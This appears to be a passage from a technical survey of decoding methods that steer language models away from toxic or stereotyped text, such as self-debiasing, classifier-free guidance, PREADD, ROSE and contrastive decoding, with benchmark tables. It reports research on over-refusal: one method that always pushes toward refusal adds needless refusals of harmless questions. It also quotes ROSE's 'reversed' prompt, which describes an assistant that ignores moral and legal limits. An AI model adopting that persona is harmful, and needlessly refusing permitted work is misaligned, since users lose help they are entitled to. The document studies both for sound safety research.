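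Three crowdworkers rated each continuation of 100 of these prompts, generated with and without self-debiasing at $\lambda=100$. Averaged over the six attributes, the share of texts they found objectionable fell from 25.2 to 12.7 percent. Perspective flagged far more of the same texts, but its share fell by a similar proportion, from 43.8 to 19.7 percent. The share that raters considered fluent rose slightly, from 83.3 to 87.0 percent, despite the higher perplexity. Plain GPT-2 often repeats itself under beam search, so the penalty may have helped by interrupting some of that repetition.

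### A prompt compared with a tuned anti-expert

Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, kept the penalty rule and changed only the source of the second prediction, which came from a copy of GPT-2 tuned on the most toxic documents in a collection of web pages rather than from GPT-2 given an introduction. They used the smallest GPT-2 and nearly the same prompts.

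Without steering, 38.9 percent of the continuations were toxic. The prompted version, which used only a few written descriptions, lowered this to 31.7 percent. Copies tuned as anti-experts on hundreds of megabytes of toxic text did about as well. The one tuned on the most toxic 5 percent of documents lowered the rate to 29.5 percent, and the one tuned on the most toxic 2 percent lowered it to 32.0 percent.

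The prompt worked surprisingly well here, given that the smallest GPT-2 is the model that failed at self-diagnosis. Apparently, an introduction can make toxic words more likely even when the model can't correctly answer questions about toxicity. However, the improvement was much smaller than with GPT-2 XL, where toxicity fell by half at $\lambda=100$.

Tuning the steered model itself reduced toxicity far more. After further training on the least toxic 5 percent of documents, it produced toxic text for 11.2 percent of the prompts, and penalizing the tokens favored by a toxic copy cut this to 5.75 percent. As in DExperts, combining wanted and unwanted text worked best, although here the wanted text changed the steered model's own weights. Perspective both selected the documents and scored the results, which probably makes all the tuned versions look better compared with the prompt.

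### How much the description matters

If self-debiasing depends on the meaning of the description, then describing the opposite should have the opposite effect. Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023) tested this with GPT-2 Large at $\lambda=100$ in *Debiasing should be Good and Bad*. They replaced "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language" with "polite, respectful, or reasonable language" and likewise reversed the other five descriptions. They also tried strings of random letters and a blank space. The table shows the average percentage of unwanted continuations on 1,200 challenging prompts.

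| Introduction in the second run | Average of six attributes |
|---|---|
| No self-debiasing | 22.2 |
| Original descriptions | 9.7 |
| Opposite descriptions | 13.0 |
| Random letters | 15.8 |
| Blank space | 19.0 |

Penalizing polite language removed nearly three quarters as much unwanted text as penalizing the original descriptions did, even though it should have made the text ruder. Penalizing random letters removed half as much as the original descriptions. The original descriptions worked best, so their meaning matters, but much of the effect doesn't depend on it.

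Morabito and colleagues conclude that the method isn't consistent with its own mechanism. The penalty rule may explain why, though they didn't test this. Any introduction shifts the model's predictions a little, and with six introductions a token has six chances to become more likely. Because the rule uses differences in probability, the most probable tokens also tend to shift the most. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, those tokens are often abusive, so penalizing likely tokens more or less at random would also reduce toxicity.

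The averages from 2021 and 2023 can't be compared directly, because Perspective changed in between. Morabito and colleagues scored self-debiasing at $\lambda=10$ before and after one Perspective update, and the average fell from 28.6 to 16.2 percent. Severe toxicity fell the most, from 36.5 to 5.1 percent, while the toxicity score barely changed.

### Results on stereotypes

Perspective doesn't measure most social biases, so Schick and colleagues also used CrowS-Pairs, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. For example, one pair has a sentence about how fat people can never really be attractive and the same sentence about thin people. The score is the percentage of pairs for which a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, and 50 is ideal.

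They tested BERT and RoBERTa, which predict hidden words in a sentence instead of continuing it. The introduction was "The following text discriminates against people because of their" followed by the type of bias, such as "gender". They set $\lambda$ to 50. The table shows the scores before and after self-debiasing.

| | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 60.5 → 56.8 | 59.7 → 56.4 | 65.5 → 58.8 |
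| Race | 58.1 → 54.5 | 60.1 → 54.1 | 64.2 → 52.3 |
| Gender | 58.0 → 51.9 | 55.3 → 54.2 | 58.4 → 54.2 |
| Disability | 61.7 → 66.7 | 76.7 → 75.0 | 70.0 → 63.3 |
| Sexual orientation | 67.9 → 77.4 | 65.5 → 69.1 | 64.3 → 67.9 |

The overall scores improved, but the scores for sexual orientation got worse for all three models. Scores for disability and occupation also worsened for BERT-base, and scores for age worsened for BERT-large. Schick and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the introduction and the test. One test pair consists of a sentence that you can't trust gay men at all and the same sentence about straight men. Both discriminate by sexual orientation, so the penalty can fall on either one. Some categories also contain only a few dozen pairs, which makes their scores unstable.

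Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, compared self-debiasing with four methods that retrain a model or alter its internal representations. They called it the strongest of the five, mainly because it consistently improved the scores of BERT and GPT-2 for gender, race and religion on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, a similar test.

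SentenceDebias, which removes a direction associated with bias from a model's representations, lowered GPT-2's StereoSet scores more than self-debiasing did in all three areas. However, the version for gender raised GPT-2's perplexity from 30.2 to 65.5, while self-debiasing raised it only to 31.9. Meade and colleagues also point out that self-debiasing changes nothing inside the model, so it can't help when someone tunes the model for another task, such as classifying texts.

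StereoSet includes a check for methods that only damage a model. Each item has a stereotyped ending, an opposite one and a meaningless one, such as "Mexican", "American" and "computer" for "our housekeeper is". The language modeling score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful ending to the meaningless one. Guessing gives a language modeling score of 50 percent but, as Meade and colleagues note, a perfect stereotype score. A lower stereotype score is therefore weak evidence of reduced bias if the language modeling score also falls sharply.

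This table shows what Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *BiasEdit* when they ran self-debiasing on newer models. The language modeling scores after self-debiasing are calculated from their results.

| | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 93.4 → 89.9 | 92.3 → 88.2 | 90.5 → 89.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 94.6 → 58.6 | 94.3 → 63.9 | 93.4 → 71.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 93.6 → 54.3 | 89.8 → 60.6 | 88.9 → 56.5 |
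| Llama 3 8B | 95.8 → 55.8 | 92.5 → 89.9 | 91.3 → 62.7 |

Stereotype scores improved in every case except Mistral on religion, but several of these models became barely able to distinguish meaningful sentences from meaningless ones. It is unclear whether the method caused this. Llama 3 lost 40 points with the gender introduction and fewer than 3 with the race introduction, although the two should differ only in the bias they name. The penalty also barely changes the weight of implausible words and can divide a plausible word's weight by at most 100, so a fall almost to chance is surprising. The code came from the survey by Meade and colleagues and may not have suited the newer models. Until someone repeats the test, the result is a reason to check self-debiasing carefully on any model newer than GPT-2.

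### Why not ask for clean text?

It seems roundabout to ask a model for abuse and then avoid the result. Schick and colleagues give three reasons for not simply asking for harmless text:

- A direct request often needs a negation, such as "The following text does not contain a threat", and language models of the time handled negation poorly.
- Penalties for several attributes are easy to combine.
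- A direct request changes every prediction. People rarely announce that a text isn't racist unless it has something to do with racism, so "The following text is not racist" makes a remark about sunny weather less likely. Self-debiasing preserves the relative probabilities of any two words that it doesn't penalize.

For GPT-2, the evidence supports them. Morabito and colleagues put a direct request beginning "Be positive, polite, respectful" before the challenging prompts. This raised the average share of unwanted text from GPT-2 Large from 22.2 to 27.3 percent, while self-debiasing had lowered it to 9.7 percent. The request contains no negation, so the problem was more general. GPT-2 had not been trained to follow instructions.

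The same request worked on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Unwanted text fell from 11.9 to 7.2 percent, and a request for rude and hateful text raised it to 32.6 percent, so this model responded to the meaning of the request. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that models trained on human feedback can avoid harmful output when told to, starting at about 22 billion parameters. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes that threshold. It also cites an earlier finding that RoBERTa-large could not use such instructions to correct bias, yet self-debiasing improved RoBERTa-large the most on CrowS-Pairs.

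Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models*, borrowed the name for a method that uses only prompts. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 15,556 multiple-choice questions that invite a stereotyped guess. In one, there is an African American student and a Caucasian student, one of whom wants an A while the other only wants to pass, and the model has to choose which student wants the A. The correct answer is always that there isn't enough information to tell.

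On a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 means that every answer follows the stereotype, the model scored 0.136. Asking it first to explain which answers rest on invalid assumptions lowered the score to 0.045. Telling it to remove bias from its answer and try again lowered the score to 0.023. Neither method requires access to token probabilities, so both work with commercial models. But Gallegos and colleagues tested only questions that the text doesn't answer, so a model that had just become less likely to commit to an answer would also score well.

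The shared name can mislead readers of recent comparisons. The "Self-Debias" baseline in *Debias It Yourself* (2026) is the prompting method of Gallegos and colleagues, while *DebiasRAG* (2026) uses the name for a method that acts during decoding. *Self-Debias* (2026) presents a third method, in which a model corrects its own answers.

Instruction tuning has not solved the problem of negation, however. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports that a model told not to use a certain word will often use it. When the instruction failed, it had lowered the word's probability only a little or not at all, and the model's late layers pushed more strongly toward the word. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that a forbidden concept becomes more accessible immediately after the instruction, and that long distracting text after the instruction makes this worse. *Moral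 Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) also casts doubt on whether models reliably recognize moral problems or make good use of feedback about them.

The first reason is therefore weaker than it was in 2021, but it still has some force. The second is now much weaker for models that follow instructions, because one request can list several attributes, so the model runs once instead of seven times. The evidence for the third is mixed. Self-debiasing does preserve the relative probabilities of unpenalized words, but the test with random letters shows that it penalizes many words for no good reason, and Schick and colleagues call it overly aggressive with harmless ones.

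A direct request can still affect the output more visibly than self-debiasing does. Given the opening "Perhaps, if Donald Trump called Canadians", the self-debiased GPT-2 continued with "stupid" and went on to mention a private conversation. GPT-3, which was instructed to be "compliant or loveable", continued with "loveable" and a remark about more successful negotiations. Morabito and colleagues could not try self-debiasing on GPT-3 because OpenAI didn't release its full probabilities, so their experiments don't show which approach works better on a model that follows instructions.

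## Classifier-free guidance and negative prompts

Like self-debiasing, classifier-free guidance runs one model with two prompts. But it subtracts logits, as DExperts does, so it can raise a token's weight as well as lower it, while self-debiasing can only penalize tokens.

### From images to text

Classifier-free guidance comes from image generation. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. To make the picture match a label, early systems adjusted each step using gradients from a separate classifier, much as PPLM does with text. In 2022, Ho and Salimans eliminated the classifier by training one model on labeled data with the label left out at random, so the model learned to predict both with and without it. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two predictions can replace the classifier. *Generative Models* (2026) reports that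 this produces much better images than classifier guidance.

According to *VSF* (2025), negative prompts came from users, who found that they could replace the prediction without a label with one for a description of an unwanted image, and the model would then avoid what the description named. Typical negative prompts are "low resolution" and "bad hands". This gets around the trouble that models have with negation, because the prompt describes the unwanted thing plainly and the minus sign in the formula negates it.

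Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, brought the method to language models. With $c$ for the prompt, $\bar c$ for the negative prompt and $\gamma$ for the guidance strength, a token's new log probability before rescaling is

$$\log P(v\mid\bar c)+\gamma\big[\log P(v\mid c)-\log P(v\mid\bar c)\big].$$

Both predictions also depend on the text generated so far. If the user gives no negative prompt, the second run omits the prompt. Unlike an image model, a language model needs no special training for this, because it can already continue a text whose beginning is missing.

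In an example from *Less is More* (2025), a language model asked for a very short description of a dragon mentions that the dragon is "capable of flight". The description no longer mentions flying when the negative prompt is "Describe its flying ability".

### The same formula as the anti-expert-only form

Collecting the terms in the guidance formula gives

$$\gamma\log P(v\mid c)-(\gamma-1)\log P(v\mid\bar c).$$

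The anti-expert-only form of DExperts is $(1+\alpha)z-\alpha z^-$. Log probabilities and logits are interchangeable here, so the two formulas are identical if the base model is the model with the prompt $c$, the anti-expert is the same model with $\bar c$, and

$$\alpha=\gamma-1.$$

Ordinary prompting is $\gamma=1$, or $\alpha=0$. A guidance strength of 3 corresponds to $\alpha=2$, the control strength that Liu and colleagues used for detoxification.

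In an invented example, a chatbot's usual instruction asks for an appropriate response, and a user changes it to ask for a sad one. The usual instruction serves as the negative prompt, and the reply can start with one of only three words.

| | Unfortunately | The | Great |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual instruction | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Sad instruction ($\gamma=1$) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| $\gamma=2$ | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
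| $\gamma=3$ | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.003 |

The new instruction makes "Unfortunately" three times as likely as before and "Great" a third as likely. Each further unit of $\gamma$ therefore multiplies the odds of "Unfortunately" against "Great" by 9.

When there is no negative prompt, classifier-free guidance subtracts the model's prediction made without the prompt, rather than a prediction of unwanted text. This favors words that depend on the prompt over words that are likely regardless of it. For the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France", Sanchez and colleagues show that guidance made words about dragons and cathedrals more likely and words like "Queensland" and "1913" less likely.

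They derive their rule for single tokens from a formula for whole texts, but this step is unsound because it ignores the normalizers, as explained in the section on generating text with three models.

### What changes when one model plays both parts

Like self-debiasing, classifier-free guidance needs no toxic comments, no tuning and no second set of weights. Both predictions use the same vocabulary, so mismatched tokenizers are not a problem. Guidance also avoids the quirks an anti-expert picks up from its tuning data, such as the style of online comments.

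Contrasting two prompts works only as well as the model follows them. If an instruction barely affects the model's output, the two predictions are nearly the same and there is little to amplify. A tuned anti-expert learns from examples instead, so it can pick up a distinction that is hard to put into words.

Guidance also doubles the computation for every token, because it requires a second pass through the full-size model, and it needs a second cache of keys and values. An expert and anti-expert that are each a tenth the size of the base model add only about a fifth to the computation.

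Guidance doubles the computation, which would also be enough to run a model twice as large. Sanchez and colleagues compared these options on nine benchmarks. Guidance did significantly better on two, the larger model did significantly better on two, and the other five showed no significant difference. They conclude that a guided model generally performs as well as one twice its size. That is somewhat too strong, because failing to find a difference doesn't establish that there is none. Guidance does use less memory than the larger model.

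Dekoninck and colleagues reduced the computation such formulas require by using speculative sampling. Their program first writes several tokens using only the part of the formula that takes less computation. It then computes the missing part for all of them in a single pass and rejects tokens so that the result follows the full formula exactly. Adding a second prompt to Llama 2 13B Chat with a weight of 0.5 normally takes two model calls per token. Speculative sampling cut this to between 1.03 and 1.12 calls, and the time per token from about 49 to about 32 milliseconds. The speedup shrinks as the weight grows, because the program then rejects more of the proposed tokens.

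Even so, *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the method is not widely used when running language models, and applies it during training instead. The extra computation is probably one reason for the limited use, and another may be that newer models follow their prompts well enough without it.

Guidance is also used with diffusion language models, which start from fully masked text and fill it in over several steps. The prediction without a prompt often comes from a fixed input, such as fully masked text. *Adaptive Classifier-Free Guidance via Dynamic Low-Confidence Masking* (2025) criticizes this input for staying the same while the model's certainty about each position changes.

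### How well guidance makes a model follow its prompt

Sanchez and colleagues tested whether guidance makes models follow their prompts more closely, but did not measure toxicity. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two LLaMA models without guidance and at $\gamma=1.5$. They used no negative prompt, and the second run received only the last token of the question or passage.

| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B |
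|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 73.6 → 81.3 | 79.1 → 84.0 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 52.5 → 58.9 | 79.7 → 84.2 |
| HellaSwag (most plausible ending) | 73.0 → 76.9 | 84.1 → 86.3 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 73.1 → 71.8 | 84.8 → 83.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 56.0 → 52.7 | 73.3 → 71.8 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 67.1 → 65.5 | 77.4 → 76.1 |

On LAMBADA, the 7-billion-parameter model outscored PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, which scored 77.9 percent. LAMBADA suits the method unusually well because its passages end in a word that readers can guess only from the wider context, and guidance penalizes words that would be likely without that context.

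Sanchez and colleagues describe the gains as consistent except on WinoGrande and the harder version of ARC, and they don't know why those two differ. But all four LLaMA models they tested also lost accuracy on BoolQ and on TriviaQA, where giving the question more weight can't supply facts missing from the model.

Their chatbot study used GPT4All-J, a small open assistant from 2023. They combined 25 edited system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, with 46 user requests. The negative prompt was the model's default system prompt. For each of 1,740 combinations, the model wrote one reply without guidance and one with a guidance strength $\gamma$ between 1 and 6. Volunteers compared the replies without knowing which was which. In one example at $\gamma=5$, the model was told to answer a question about the Cambridge Analytica scandal enthusiastically. The unguided reply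 was a dry summary, while the guided one began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!"

The study collected 611 votes from 71 people. At $\gamma=3$, 75 percent of votes favored the guided reply for following the system prompt, and 52 percent favored it for relevance to the user's request, so guidance did no visible harm to relevance at that strength. Relevance suffered at $\gamma=4$ and above. If the votes were spread evenly over the six strengths, only about 100 concern $\gamma=3$, and the 75 percent figure has a margin of error of roughly 8 points. The default prompt describes nothing objectionable, so the study supports guidance as a way to emphasize a new instruction but provides little evidence about avoiding bad content.

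Guidance makes a model's output less varied. On 32,902 prompts, it reduced the average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of Falcon 7B's next-token distribution from 5.4 to 4.7. If these figures use natural logarithms, the drop is like going from 220 equally likely tokens to 110. The anti-expert-only form also tends to make output less varied. But guidance does more than lower the temperature, since only about half of the tokens in the nucleus at $p=0.9$ were the same with and without guidance.

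In programming, the loss of variety can outweigh the benefit. Sanchez and colleagues tested CodeGen 350M, a small model for writing Python, on 164 tasks. At a temperature of 0.2, a single attempt passed the tests 11.0 percent of the time without guidance, 11.8 percent at $\gamma=1.1$ and 8.6 percent at $\gamma=2$. The share of tasks solved at least once in 100 attempts fell from 22.0 percent without guidance to 20.1 percent at $\gamma=1.1$ and 17.6 percent at $\gamma=2$. With guidance, the model never solved some tasks that it had occasionally solved without it. On arithmetic word problems, larger models also gained accuracy at low strengths and lost it at high ones. The best value for the chatbot would have been too high for code, so users have to find a suitable strength for each kind of task.

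As in DExperts, strong guidance can also promote tokens that make no sense. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) therefore combines a negative prompt with candidate truncation based on the ordinary prompt, and reports that this works well.

### PREADD: negative prompts against toxicity and bias

Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, applied the same arithmetic to the tasks that DExperts was built for. PREADD runs the model on the text alone and on the text after a prefix $r$, then multiplies the difference between the predictions by a number $m$:

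$$\log P(v)+m\big[\log P(v\mid r)-\log P(v)\big].$$

A positive $m$ steers generation toward the prefix, and a negative $m$ steers it away. Pei and colleagues used $m=-1$ to reduce toxicity. This setting gives $P(v)^2/P(v\mid r)$, which is the anti-expert-only form with $\alpha=1$.

One version uses a fixed prefix to introduce a text with negative stereotypes, threats, sexual content or profanity, much like the introductions in self-debiasing. Another picks a new prefix for each prompt, choosing the most similar of 1,000 very toxic sentences. The base model was OPT 6.7B, which Meta released in 2022.

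The tuned competitor was FUDGE, which uses a small model to estimate how likely the finished text is to have an attribute and adjust each token's probability accordingly. Pei and colleagues tuned a 125-million-parameter model for this on the RealToxicityPrompts labels. They did not test DExperts. The table gives the average Perspective score of 32-token continuations, followed by their perplexity.

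| | 1,000 random prompts | 1,000 most toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B without steering | 0.152 / 49.9 | 0.375 / 62.9 |
| Prompt asking for nontoxic text | 0.200 / 54.3 | 0.441 / 66.3 |
| FUDGE | 0.128 / 22.1 | 0.355 / 26.6 |
| PREADD, fixed prefix | 0.134 / 51.7 | 0.299 / 69.1 |
| PREADD, chosen prefix | 0.122 / 56.6 | 0.326 / 75.5 |

On random prompts, PREADD and FUDGE were statistically indistinguishable. On the most toxic prompts, PREADD with the fixed prefix reduced toxicity by 20 percent and FUDGE by 5 percent. FUDGE should have had an advantage, because its training labels came from Perspective. Its perplexity isn't comparable, since it sampled from only the 100 most likely tokens while the other methods sampled from the full vocabulary. Asking the model not to write toxic text increased toxicity, as it did with GPT-2.

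Human raters judged 400 continuations of toxic prompts from each method, marking 56.0 percent of the unsteered texts and 43.8 percent of PREADD's as toxic. The differences in fluency and relevance were not significant. In an earlier, smaller round, raters chose between two texts and preferred the unsteered model's on fluency by 41 to 32 percent and on relevance by 42 to 31 percent. Pei and colleagues dropped this design because it penalized texts that were only slightly less fluent. Their objection is reasonable, but the result still suggests that PREADD reduces fluency and relevance in ways that yes-or-no ratings don't capture.

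The PREADD paper measured gender bias by how far the probability of a female pronoun was from one half in sentences about 40 occupations. Subtracting the effect of a prefix that announces gender stereotypes reduced the average distance from 0.201 to 0.157, while FUDGE, trained on 792 examples, had no effect. However, the results for individual occupations suggest that PREADD made female pronouns likelier overall rather than reducing stereotyping. Their probability rose for 33 of the 40 occupations, including eight of the ten for which they were already the likelier choice. It moved closer to one half for farmers, from 0.21 to 0.44, but further away for hairdressers, from 0.70 to 0.75, and for salespeople, from 0.48 to 0.68. The prefix seems to have favored male pronouns in general, so subtracting its effect favored female ones. The average improved because the probability had started below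 one half for most occupations.

For sentiment, Pei and colleagues used a positive multiplier, $m=2$, to continue film reviews in the opposite tone.

| | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B without steering | 16.8% | 14.1% |
| Prompt asking for the sentiment | 30.7% | 36.5% |
| FUDGE | 53.2% | 55.1% |
| PREADD | 63.1% | 62.4% |

Perplexity rose from roughly 50 to 68. PREADD succeeded about equally often in both directions, unlike DExperts, which was much less successful at turning negative prompts positive than the reverse. The tasks differ too much to say which method is better. When the multiplier's absolute value exceeded 2.5, the text tended to become incoherent, mostly when steering toward a prefix. Pei and colleagues recommend truncation to counter this, though they sampled without it.

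Dekoninck and colleagues tested plain subtraction, which is PREADD with $m=-1.5$, on replies to toxic 4chan messages. On Llama 2 13B, its average toxicity was 0.208, compared with 0.234 for FUDGE and 0.251 for self-debiasing at $\lambda=10$. The three methods ranked in the same order on the other two models. Subtracting the union and adding a toxicity classifier gave the best results, lowering the Llama 2 13B average to 0.162, so a trained component can still reduce toxicity that prompting alone does not remove.

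### Reversed system prompts

The base models in these toxicity tests had no instruction tuning. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, tried the subtraction on chat assistants. Their method, ROSE, runs the assistant once with its normal system prompt, which asks for helpful and harmless answers, and once with a reversed one. The reversed prompt describes a dishonest and disrespectful assistant that must answer every question and ignore moral and legal limits. ROSE then picks the token with the highest value of

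$$z-\lambda z^-,$$

where $z^-$ are the logits under the reversed prompt.

ROSE's weights, $1$ and $-\lambda$, don't sum to one, unlike those in guidance. But ROSE always picks the highest-scoring token, and dividing every score by the same positive number, $1-\lambda$, doesn't change which token scores highest. With $\lambda=0.5$, its setting for generating text, ROSE therefore picks the same tokens as the anti-expert-only form with $\alpha=1$ and guidance with $\gamma=2$. Its setting for multiple-choice questions, $\lambda=0.7$, corresponds to $\alpha=2.3$.

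Performance dropped at $\lambda=1.1$. Zhong, Ding and colleagues say that large values disturb the logits of normal tokens, and the formula shows how. If the change of prompt affects two tokens equally, their scores differ by $1-\lambda$ times their original difference. At $\lambda=1.1$ this factor is negative, so ROSE prefers the less likely token. Dekoninck and colleagues rule out this case by requiring the weights to have a positive sum.

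ROSE produced the largest improvement in Alpaca 13B, an early instruction-tuned model. On HarmfulQA, a set of 1,960 harmful questions, it raised the model's share of safe answers from 60.3 to 74.3 percent, as judged by ChatGPT. On CValues, a multiple-choice test about responsible behavior, Alpaca 7B improved from 68.8 to 72.5 percent. Gains on this test varied among assistants already trained on human preferences. Llama 2 Chat 7B improved from 75.8 to 79.6 percent, but Qwen Chat 7B only from 89.19 to 89.25 percent.

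When Zhong, Ding and colleagues replaced the reversed prompt with nonsense about a pineapple-scented juggler, ROSE still achieved 79 percent of its full gain on CValues. With no system prompt in the second run, it achieved 71 percent. Morabito and colleagues found something similar when they used random letters in self-debiasing. On SafetyBench, another multiple-choice test, only the proper reversed prompt improved the English score, from 60.2 percent without ROSE to 60.7 percent. The score fell to 59.6 percent with the nonsense and to 55.1 percent with no prompt in the second run.

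A model can also look safe by refusing too much. XSTest, one of the benchmarks, contains 200 questions that an assistant should refuse and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous. The ROSE paper reports results only for the 200 questions that should be refused.

Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, measured both sides on three newer assistants: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. They isolated the tendency to refuse by comparing the model's logits with and without the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" and turned the difference into a probability distribution. Adding this distribution to the model's predictions encourages refusals, and subtracting it discourages them. The table gives the share of questions the models refused. The first row is calculated from their results for each model.

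| | Harmless questions | Malicious questions |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 29.5% | 99.5% |
| Always add | 48.0% | 99.9% |
| Always subtract | 14.8% | 97.5% |
| AdaCD | 19.2% | 99.6% |

Always adding the distribution improved results by 0.4 percentage points on malicious questions, which the models already refused almost always, and worsened them by 18.5 points on harmless ones. Qi and colleagues class ROSE as a method that always pushes toward refusal, but they did not test it. ROSE subtracts a compliant prompt instead of adding a refusing one, so its rate of needless refusals could be different.

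The AdaCD method decides at each token whether to add or subtract the distribution. It finds the most likely token when the model is told to refuse. If that token is also the most likely without the instruction, and its probability is about the same, AdaCD adds the distribution. Otherwise, it subtracts it. For a harmless question about killing in a video game, Qwen3 had given "Sure" a probability of 0.4 percent as the first word, and most of the rest went to openings such as "I" and "As". Subtracting the distribution raised "Sure" to 9.7 percent and "Kill" from 0.9 to 90.3 percent.

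AdaCD intervenes only in the first few tokens of a reply, which usually determine whether the assistant refuses. Its average time per token was therefore 2 to 5 percent higher than without intervention, while SelfCD, an earlier method that also contrasts two prompts, took about twice as long.

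## Later systems that subtract one model from another

DExperts needs a collection of toxic text to train its anti-expert. Later systems apply the same subtraction to other pairs of models, where the subtracted model may be small, untuned, or trained on data that someone wants forgotten. Other researchers have moved the subtraction into a model's weights or training data, so that only one model has to run to generate text.

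### Contrastive decoding: subtracting a smaller model

Small language models repeat themselves and drift off topic more often than large ones. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to improve the text of a large model. It subtracts the log probabilities of a small model, called the amateur, from those of a large model in the same family, called the expert. Despite its name, the expert plays the role of the base model in DExperts, and the method adds no third model.

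With $P$ for the large model's probabilities and $P_{\text{small}}$ for the small one's, a token's score is

$$s(v)=\begin{cases}\log P(v)-\log P_{\text{small}}(v) & \text{if } P(v)\ge 0.1\,\max_u P(u)\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The program then uses beam search to find a continuation with a high total score. In one example, the large model is biased toward repeating "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" from earlier in the text, and gives the correct word, "1961", a probability of only 0.1. The small model has an even stronger bias toward these repetitions, so the subtraction ranks "1961" first.

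Contrastive decoding is the limiting case of the anti-expert-only form. Dividing that form's logits by $\alpha$ gives $(1+1/\alpha)z-z^-$, which ranks the tokens in the same order and approaches the contrastive score as $\alpha$ grows. The large model's own probability then matters only for the cut-off, and the method fails without it. In the "1961" example, the token "NetMessage" has a probability of 3 in a billion under the large model and 8 in 100 trillion under the small one, a ratio of almost 40,000, which is higher than for any sensible word. When Li, Holtzman and colleagues removed the cut-off, perplexity rose from 18 to about 200,000.

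The amateur learned from the same sort of text as the large model, only less well, whereas the anti-expert in DExperts learned from toxic comments and assigns abuse a higher probability. If the amateur and the large model assign an insult the same probability, subtracting one from the other does nothing to suppress it. Li, Holtzman and colleagues measured coherence, fluency and variety, but not toxicity.

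Contrastive decoding relies on a difference in size between its two models, although such differences interfered with DetoxiGen's subtraction. Among the GPT-2 models, pairing the largest with the smallest gave the best text. The small model, called the amateur, must still make the same kinds of mistakes as the large one. Using a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, as the amateur produced much worse text.

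Human raters compared contrastive decoding with nucleus sampling on 256-token continuations of news, Wikipedia articles and stories. On average, they judged contrastive decoding more coherent 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling, and more fluent 1.4 times as often. For story continuations by GPT-2 XL, however, they judged nucleus sampling more fluent, by 49 to 40 percent.

The log probabilities help explain the improvement. On Wikipedia text, repetitive passages averaged $-0.79$ per token and human-written ones $-3.20$, so a search for the most probable text would produce repetition. Under the contrastive score, the human text scored higher, at 0.62 against 0.21. The advantage disappears when the small model's most probable outputs are also good. In summarization, subtracting a small model gave worse results than ordinary beam search.

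### Proxy-tuning: adding the effect of tuning

Proxy-tuning uses the full DExperts formula to turn a large pretrained model into an assistant without tuning it. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) added the logits of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to those of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter base models and subtracted the logits of the untuned 7-billion-parameter model, using a control strength of 1.

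The anti-expert here is an ordinary pretrained model rather than one trained to produce undesirable text. Subtracting its logits from those of the small chat model leaves what tuning changed. Rearranging the sum $z+z^+-z^-$ as $z^++(z-z^-)$ gives the small chat model's logits plus the difference between those of the large and small pretrained models, a contrast also used in contrastive decoding.

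Mitchell and colleagues had used this arithmetic in emulated fine-tuning to separate the effects of model size and tuning. Liu, Han and colleagues tested it on standard benchmarks. The figures are percentages, and lower is better only in the first column.

| | Toxic responses | Truthful and informative answers | School mathematics | Open-ended instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat model alone | 0.0 | 81.3 | 23.0 | 82.5 |
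| 13B, untuned | 70.4 | 49.1 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 13B, proxy-tuned | 0.1 | 82.0 | 26.4 | 83.4 |
| 13B, directly tuned | 0.0 | 80.4 | 32.4 | 87.3 |
| 70B, untuned | 67.4 | 53.9 | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 70B, proxy-tuned | 0.0 | 85.1 | 32.0 | 88.0 |
| 70B, directly tuned | 0.0 | 79.6 | 51.8 | 90.4 |

Proxy-tuning closed 91 percent of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned models at 13B and 88 percent at 70B, averaged over these four measures and a multiple-choice test of truthfulness. Results varied widely between measures. At 70B, proxy-tuning closed only 53 percent of the gap in mathematics but 121 percent in truthful and informative answers, where it did better than direct tuning.

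The small chat model already produced no toxic responses by itself, so the toxicity result shows only that a large model can acquire this behavior from a small one. The behavior also differs from that of DExperts. The test, ToxiGen, gives the model a list of hateful statements about a group and checks whether it adds another. In the example that Liu, Han and colleagues print, the proxy-tuned model declines and objects to the statements, whereas DExperts is meant to produce a harmless continuation.

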